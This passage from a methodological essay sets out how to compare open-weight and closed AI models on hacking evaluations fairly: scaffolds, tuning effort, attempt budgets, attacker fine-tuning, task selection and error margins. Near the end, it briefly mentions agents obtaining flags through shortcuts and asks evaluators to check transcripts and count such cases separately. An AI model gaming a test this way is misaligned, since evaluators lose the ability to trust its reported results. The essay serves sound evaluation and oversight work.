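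Two of the conditions probably made open-weight models' lag behind closed ones look too short. AISI's July post doesn't say whether the closed models had their system safeguards on, and any refusals would have made those models easier to match. Both of CAISI's hacking tests are public, which probably helps the newer, open-weight model more.

Fine-tuning is the condition most likely to matter, because its effects can be as large as the gap. None of the five evaluations included fine-tuning before testing. CyberFactory's training raised Qwen 3.5's CyberGym score by 28.5 points, about as much as GLM-5.2 would have needed to match the April models on CTF-Archive-Diamond. GLM-5.2 might not gain as much, because OpenAI's attempt with GPT-OSS was much less successful and GLM-5.2 had already had more training for agent work than Qwen 3.5.

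## What a fair comparison requires

People ask four questions about the gap, and each needs its own test. The invented scores below show the percentage of hacking tasks that one closed model and one open-weight model each solve in a single attempt with each of three scaffolds.

| | Simple loop | Closed developer's scaffold | Open-weight developer's scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 52 | 66 | 50 | 56 |
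| Open-weight model | 40 | 38 | 48 | 42 |
| Measured gap | 12 | 28 | 2 | 14 |

A matched comparison tests which model is better when both have the same scaffold, tools, prompts and limits. With the simple loop, the gap is 12 points. The 28-point and 2-point gaps also come from matched comparisons, so the size of the gap depends on which setup the models share.

To find out what each model can do at its best, the evaluator runs a best-effort comparison. The evaluator puts equal effort into finding a setup that suits each model, then tests each model with its own setup. The closed model scores 66 and the open-weight model 48, a gap of 18 points.

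A buyer or a budget-limited attacker wants to know how many tasks each model can solve for a fixed sum. Suppose an attempt costs $5 with the closed model and $1 with the open-weight one. With a budget of $5 per task, the closed model gets one attempt and still solves 66% of tasks. The open-weight model gets five attempts, and if at least one succeeds on 72% of tasks, that model leads by 6 percentage points.

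Finally, a fair comparison has to account for what an attacker could achieve by modifying the open weights. If fine-tuning raises the open-weight model's single-attempt success rate from 48% to 57%, the closed model leads by 9 percentage points. Fine-tuning is a one-off cost, which Wei and colleagues count separately from the computing power used during the attack. Training that costs $100,000 adds $10 per target for an attacker with 10,000 targets, but $10,000 per target for an attacker with ten.

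The closed model is therefore 12, 18 or 9 points ahead, or 6 behind, and all four figures are correct.

Real models can diverge in a similar way. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on 82 difficult tasks from many fields. In Terminus-2, which both models used, GPT-5.5 solved 16 tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 8, a gap of about 10 points. GPT-5.5 solved 23 in OpenAI's Codex, which widens the gap between the models' best scores to about 18 points. But that Codex run cost $178, or $7.70 per solved task, while GLM-5.2's run in Terminus-2 cost $52, or $6.50 per solved task. By that measure, GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead. (Each model ran each task only once per scaffold, so one or two lucky solves would change the order.)

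### Measuring how well a model suits a scaffold

In the invented example, the closed developer's scaffold helps one model and hurts the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the part of a score that the model's average and the scaffold's average don't explain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, calculate it as

interaction = score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average.

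They apply the formula to the share of runs that finish properly, but it also works for solve rates. The closed developer's scaffold averages 52 across the two models, and the overall average is 49. The closed model's interaction with that scaffold is 66 − 56 − 52 + 49 = +7, and the open-weight model's is 38 − 42 − 52 + 49 = −7. Together, these interactions widen the average gap of 14 points to the 28 in the table. In the open-weight developer's scaffold, the interactions are −6 and +6, which reduce the gap to 2. In the simple loop, they are only −1 and +1.

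If every interaction were zero, all three scaffolds would give a gap of 14, and the evaluator could use any of them. When the interactions are large, the gap depends on the scaffold, and averaging isn't neutral because the result depends on which scaffolds the evaluator includes. Adding a near-copy of the closed developer's scaffold, with the same scores, would raise the average from 14 to 17.5.

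### When identical conditions favor one model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report an extreme case. They ran four open-weight models in four scaffolds, with four attempts at each task, and ran GPT-5.5 in Codex for reference. On 45 software repair tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 65.6%. MiniMax M3 averaged 30.6% in Codex and 62.8% in OpenCode, an independent scaffold. GPT-5.5's lead is therefore 35 points if both models use Codex and less than 3 if MiniMax M3 uses OpenCode. GPT-5.5 might also have scored higher in OpenCode, but the researchers didn't test it there.

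The same scaffold can also help a competitor's model. On a test of long-context planning, MiniMax M3 scored 87% in Codex and no more than 24% in any other scaffold. GPT-5.5 scored 76%. Evaluators can only find out whether a scaffold suits a model by testing them together.

A comparison can be lopsided even when every model gets the same instructions. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on 56 brain-imaging tasks, using the same agent framework for all of them. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the instructions set out the analysis protocol, and by 0.291 when they didn't. Without the protocol, scores fell by an average of 0.38 for the open-weight models and only 0.09 for the closed ones. The best closed model scored 0.994 with the protocol, so the scale's maximum may have hidden some of its lead. In hacking tests, the equivalent choice is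 whether to give the agent a written attack procedure, and that should depend on whether the attacker being studied would have one.

The time limit can matter in the same way. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that the closed Claude Sonnet 5 was more sensitive to running time than to how much information it was given, while two open-weight models were most sensitive to information. If that holds for hacking, a longer shared time limit would favor the closed model and a fuller task description would favor the open-weight ones.

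Published guidance differs on how to handle this. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the network behind the closest thing to a common rulebook, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that how far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal. It formally excludes tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. The draft guidelines in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* do cover agents. (NIST is the US standards agency that houses CAISI.)

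AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* aims to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities, which supports best-effort testing. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues would instead remove scaffolding until the model makes every decision the test is said to measure, or report the score as a result for the whole system. Much of this disagreement disappears once the evaluator says which question the test is meant to answer.

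A more substantive disagreement concerns how much scaffolds matter. Across 54 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between scaffolds. That seems to conflict with a scaffold moving MiniMax M3's score by 32 points. But the eight models in their analysis, all closed, ranged from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so large differences between models were almost guaranteed. Among models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold can still determine their ranking.

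### Every model in every scaffold

The best design is to run every model in every scaffold, including a simple loop, each developer's own scaffold and at least one good independent one. Shi and colleagues did part of this by testing each model in both Terminus-2 and a second scaffold. The second scaffold was the developer's own for GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, but for the Chinese models it was Claude Code, which is made by a competitor.

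If a developer has no scaffold of its own, evaluators can reasonably substitute an independent one that works well with other models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues checked this by choosing a scaffold based on two models and trying it on a third. They chose OpenCode every time, and it was the best scaffold for two of the three models and close to the best for the other. All three models were open-weight, so evaluators would need to repeat the check with closed models.

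Equal tuning is harder to arrange because no single unit measures effort. Evaluators can at least set the same limits on working hours, setups tried and computing costs for each model. Starace points out that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did less for the others. That is understandable when time is short, but it can make those two models look better than the rest.

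Tuning also has to use separate tasks from the final test. The International Network suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. With 70 hacking tasks, that would leave only 14 to 21 for the final test, far too few to measure a gap. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. For hacking, it would be better to tune on old public challenges and save all 70 private tasks for the final test, provided the two sets require similar skills.

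AISI also asks its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot and report changes that didn't help. Failed attempts are worth publishing because they let outsiders check whether the evaluator tried equally hard with both models.

Token budgets should rise until another doubling adds little to any model's score, perhaps less than 2 points. Since success tends to rise with the logarithm of the token budget, some models may still be improving when the evaluator runs out of money. In that case, the evaluator should publish the whole curve and say that it hadn't flattened, because a single score wouldn't show whether the gap was widening or closing when testing stopped.

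### Choosing tasks and catching faults

The final tasks should be new to both models, but even new tasks can bias the comparison if the evaluator chose them based on one side's failures. Shi and colleagues built their 82-task set by keeping only tasks on which three leading closed models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts, and they used no open-weight models in that filter. Selecting tasks on which closed models often fail tends to lower the scores of those models and of similar successors, which would narrow the gap.

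*SecProbe* (2026), a cybersecurity test for coding agents, shows one way to avoid this. Its developers used six models to build and calibrate the tasks, fixed the set, then tested three other models. They also aimed new tasks at ability levels that the existing tasks measured poorly. They needed 244 tasks to reach their target precision this way, compared with 328 when they created tasks at random. A similar test of the gap could use equal numbers of open-weight and closed models to build the tasks, then compare other models of both kinds.

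Evaluators also have to check that the tasks work. Shi and colleagues' reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. Some had tests that failed correct solutions because of details missing from the instructions.

An evaluator who reads only the scores can mistake a fault in the test machine for a weakness in the model. In *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026), a step that packages software failed in all 33 baseline trials that reached it, because the host machine lacked a Linux feature.

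The International Network recommends checking for a badly hosted model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores. It suggests using the exploratory tasks for this, but five tasks can reveal only a gross failure, because the 95% margin of error at a score near 50% would be about 44 points. Running a few hundred questions from a public test, including some that require tool calls, would be more informative.

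Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also record the share of runs that end normally and submit something the scoring program can read. A low share suggests a problem with the scaffold, the host or the model's use of them, but a high share doesn't rule one out. On a set of office-style tasks, Kimi K2.7 finished every run properly in Codex but scored only 12 out of 100, while in OpenCode it finished 88% properly and scored 70.

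Evaluators still need to check transcripts to confirm that the agent obtained its flags legitimately, and they need to record refusals separately from failures. Kassianik and colleagues scored Claude Fable 5 at 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools.

### How many tasks and attempts

Suppose two models each attempt 70 tasks once and both score near 50%. If the evaluator treats the two scores as separate results, the standard error of the difference is

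√(0.25/70 + 0.25/70) ≈ 0.085.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 17 points. In the invented example, the 12-point matched gap could easily be due to chance, and the 18-point best-effort gap barely exceeds the margin.

Comparing the models task by task helps because they tend to find the same tasks hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired method and gives the formulas. For two models with K attempts each at n tasks,

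95% margin = 1.96 × √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n).

Here σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much each model's result on the same task varies from run to run. The other term, ω², measures how much the true difference between the models varies from task to task. Repeated attempts reduce only the run-to-run part.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, pairing their answers by question roughly halves the variance. On a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest statistically significant difference was typically 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. Also averaging repeated answers to each question reduced it to 2 to 4 points.

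With 70 hacking tasks, halving the variance cuts the margin of error from 17 points to 12. The table extends this to repeated attempts, assuming a run-to-run variance of 0.10 for each model and a task-to-task variance of 0.05. These values are invented to fit Wang's finding that run-to-run noise is usually the larger part of the variance. The costs assume $10 per attempt, about what AISI paid on average for its 50-million-token runs.

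| Attempts per task | Margin without pairing | Margin with pairing | Cost for two models in one scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 points | 12 points | $1,400 |
| 2 | 15 points | 9 points | $2,800 |
| 5 | 14 points | 7 points | $7,000 |
| 10 | 13 points | 6 points | $14,000 |

Pairing needs no extra runs, but both models must attempt the same tasks and the evaluator must have each model's result on every task. Published averages from two separate reports aren't enough. Going from five to ten attempts per task doubles the cost but narrows the paired margin by less than a point. More attempts alone can't bring the margin below about 5 points, because the 70 tasks are only a sample of the possible ones, so narrowing it further requires more tasks.

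Testing two models with five attempts per task in each of three scaffolds would take 2,100 runs and cost $21,000. A government institute could afford that, though extra models and larger budgets would quickly raise the cost.

The smallest gap that a test can reliably detect is also larger than the margin. With five attempts, a true gap of 7 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The true gap would have to be about 10 points to have an 80% chance of reaching it. Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions so that they can reliably detect a 3-point difference. (Miller's example gets one of the variances wrong, and its assumptions actually give about 730.) Few hacking tests are close to that size.

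### Mistakes that make results look too certain

An evaluator who runs five attempts at each of 70 tasks should average the attempts at each task before calculating the margin of error. Treating all 350 attempts as independent would give an unpaired margin of about 7 points, when the correct one is 14.

Related tasks cause the same problem. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. ExploitBench may be similar, since all 41 of its bugs are in the same browser engine.

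Researchers disagree about whether these formulas suit small tests. Miller relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation usually makes the margins too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and they recommend Bayesian and other alternatives. The problem is clearest for scores near 0% or 100%. Kimi K3 scored 0 out of 41 on the top mark of ExploitBench, and the simple formula gives that score a margin of zero, as if the result were certain.

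NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report that favors a third approach, fitting one statistical model to all the results with separate terms for the AI models and the difficulty of each question. NIST tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. Starace used a similar model to test for interactions between AI models and scaffolds. The efficiency comes from assumptions about how difficulty varies, which are hard to check with only 70 tasks.

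Measuring an interaction between model and scaffold takes more data than measuring a gap. In the invented example, the gap is 26 points wider in the closed developer's scaffold than in the open-weight developer's. With five attempts per task, the margin of error on that difference would be about 10 points if the errors in the two gaps are independent. A test of this size would easily detect a 26-point difference, but it could miss a smaller interaction that is still large enough to change an estimate of the gap expressed in months.

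Comparing many combinations of model and scaffold also produces false discoveries. Five models in three scaffolds make 15 combinations and 105 possible pairs. If all 15 were equally good, about five pairs would still differ significantly at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, corrects for this across every pair, including those an evaluator might leave out of the report.

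Choosing the highest-scoring setup for each model creates a similar bias. Suppose several setups are equally good and each gets one attempt at the 70 tasks, with the run-to-run noise assumed above. The highest-scoring of three would look about 3 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of ten about 6. An evaluator who tried ten setups for the closed model and one for the open-weight model would add about 6 points to the gap by luck. Choosing the setup on practice tasks and then running it on the final tasks removes this bias.

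### Missing skill or poor elicitation?

Even a large, careful test can't fully explain why a model failed. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar ran open-weight and closed models against 54 usable web targets and read the records of 54 failures. In only one failure had the model never found the weakness. In 46, the model attacked the right weakness but couldn't finish the attack. One agent named the correct technique three times in 40 turns and did something else each time.

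A model that fails to carry out a technique may be incapable of it, or it may have needed a different prompt, a longer run or another attempt. Koyalwar tried two ways of telling these cases apart, and their results differed by a factor of about five. The open-weight models together solved 52 targets and the closed ones 48, but changes to Koyalwar's scaffold moved the results by more than this four-target gap. Koyalwar sensibly concludes that the test couldn't measure a difference between the two groups, not that they are equal.

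A better setup may always exist, so each best-effort score is only a minimum for what the model can do, and the difference between two such scores could be larger or smaller than the true gap. In the invented example, the models score 66 and 48, a difference of 18 points. The true gap would be 5 points if they could reach 70 and 65, or 30 points if they could reach 80 and 50.

Evaluators can narrow the range by plotting each model's best practice score against the hours spent tuning. If both curves have been flat for a while, it is less likely that either model could score much higher with more tuning. But a flat curve may also mean that the team has run out of ideas, which is a good reason to let outsiders try tuning the models.

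### Reporting checklist

A report on the gap should include:

- which of the four questions it answers, and the release dates of the models it compares
- the score of every model in every scaffold, with the version, tools and prompts
- the hours, computing costs and number of setups tried for each model, including changes that didn't help
- the number of attempts, how they count towards the score, and results at several budgets
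- any fine-tuning, with its cost and the source of the practice tasks
- who hosted each model, with what settings, and how its results on a public test compare with the developer's
- how the evaluator chose the tasks, who had access to them, and which models helped select them
- separate counts of refusals, technical faults, exhausted budgets and flags obtained through shortcuts
- the paired difference between the models with its margin of error, and task-level results that others can reanalyse
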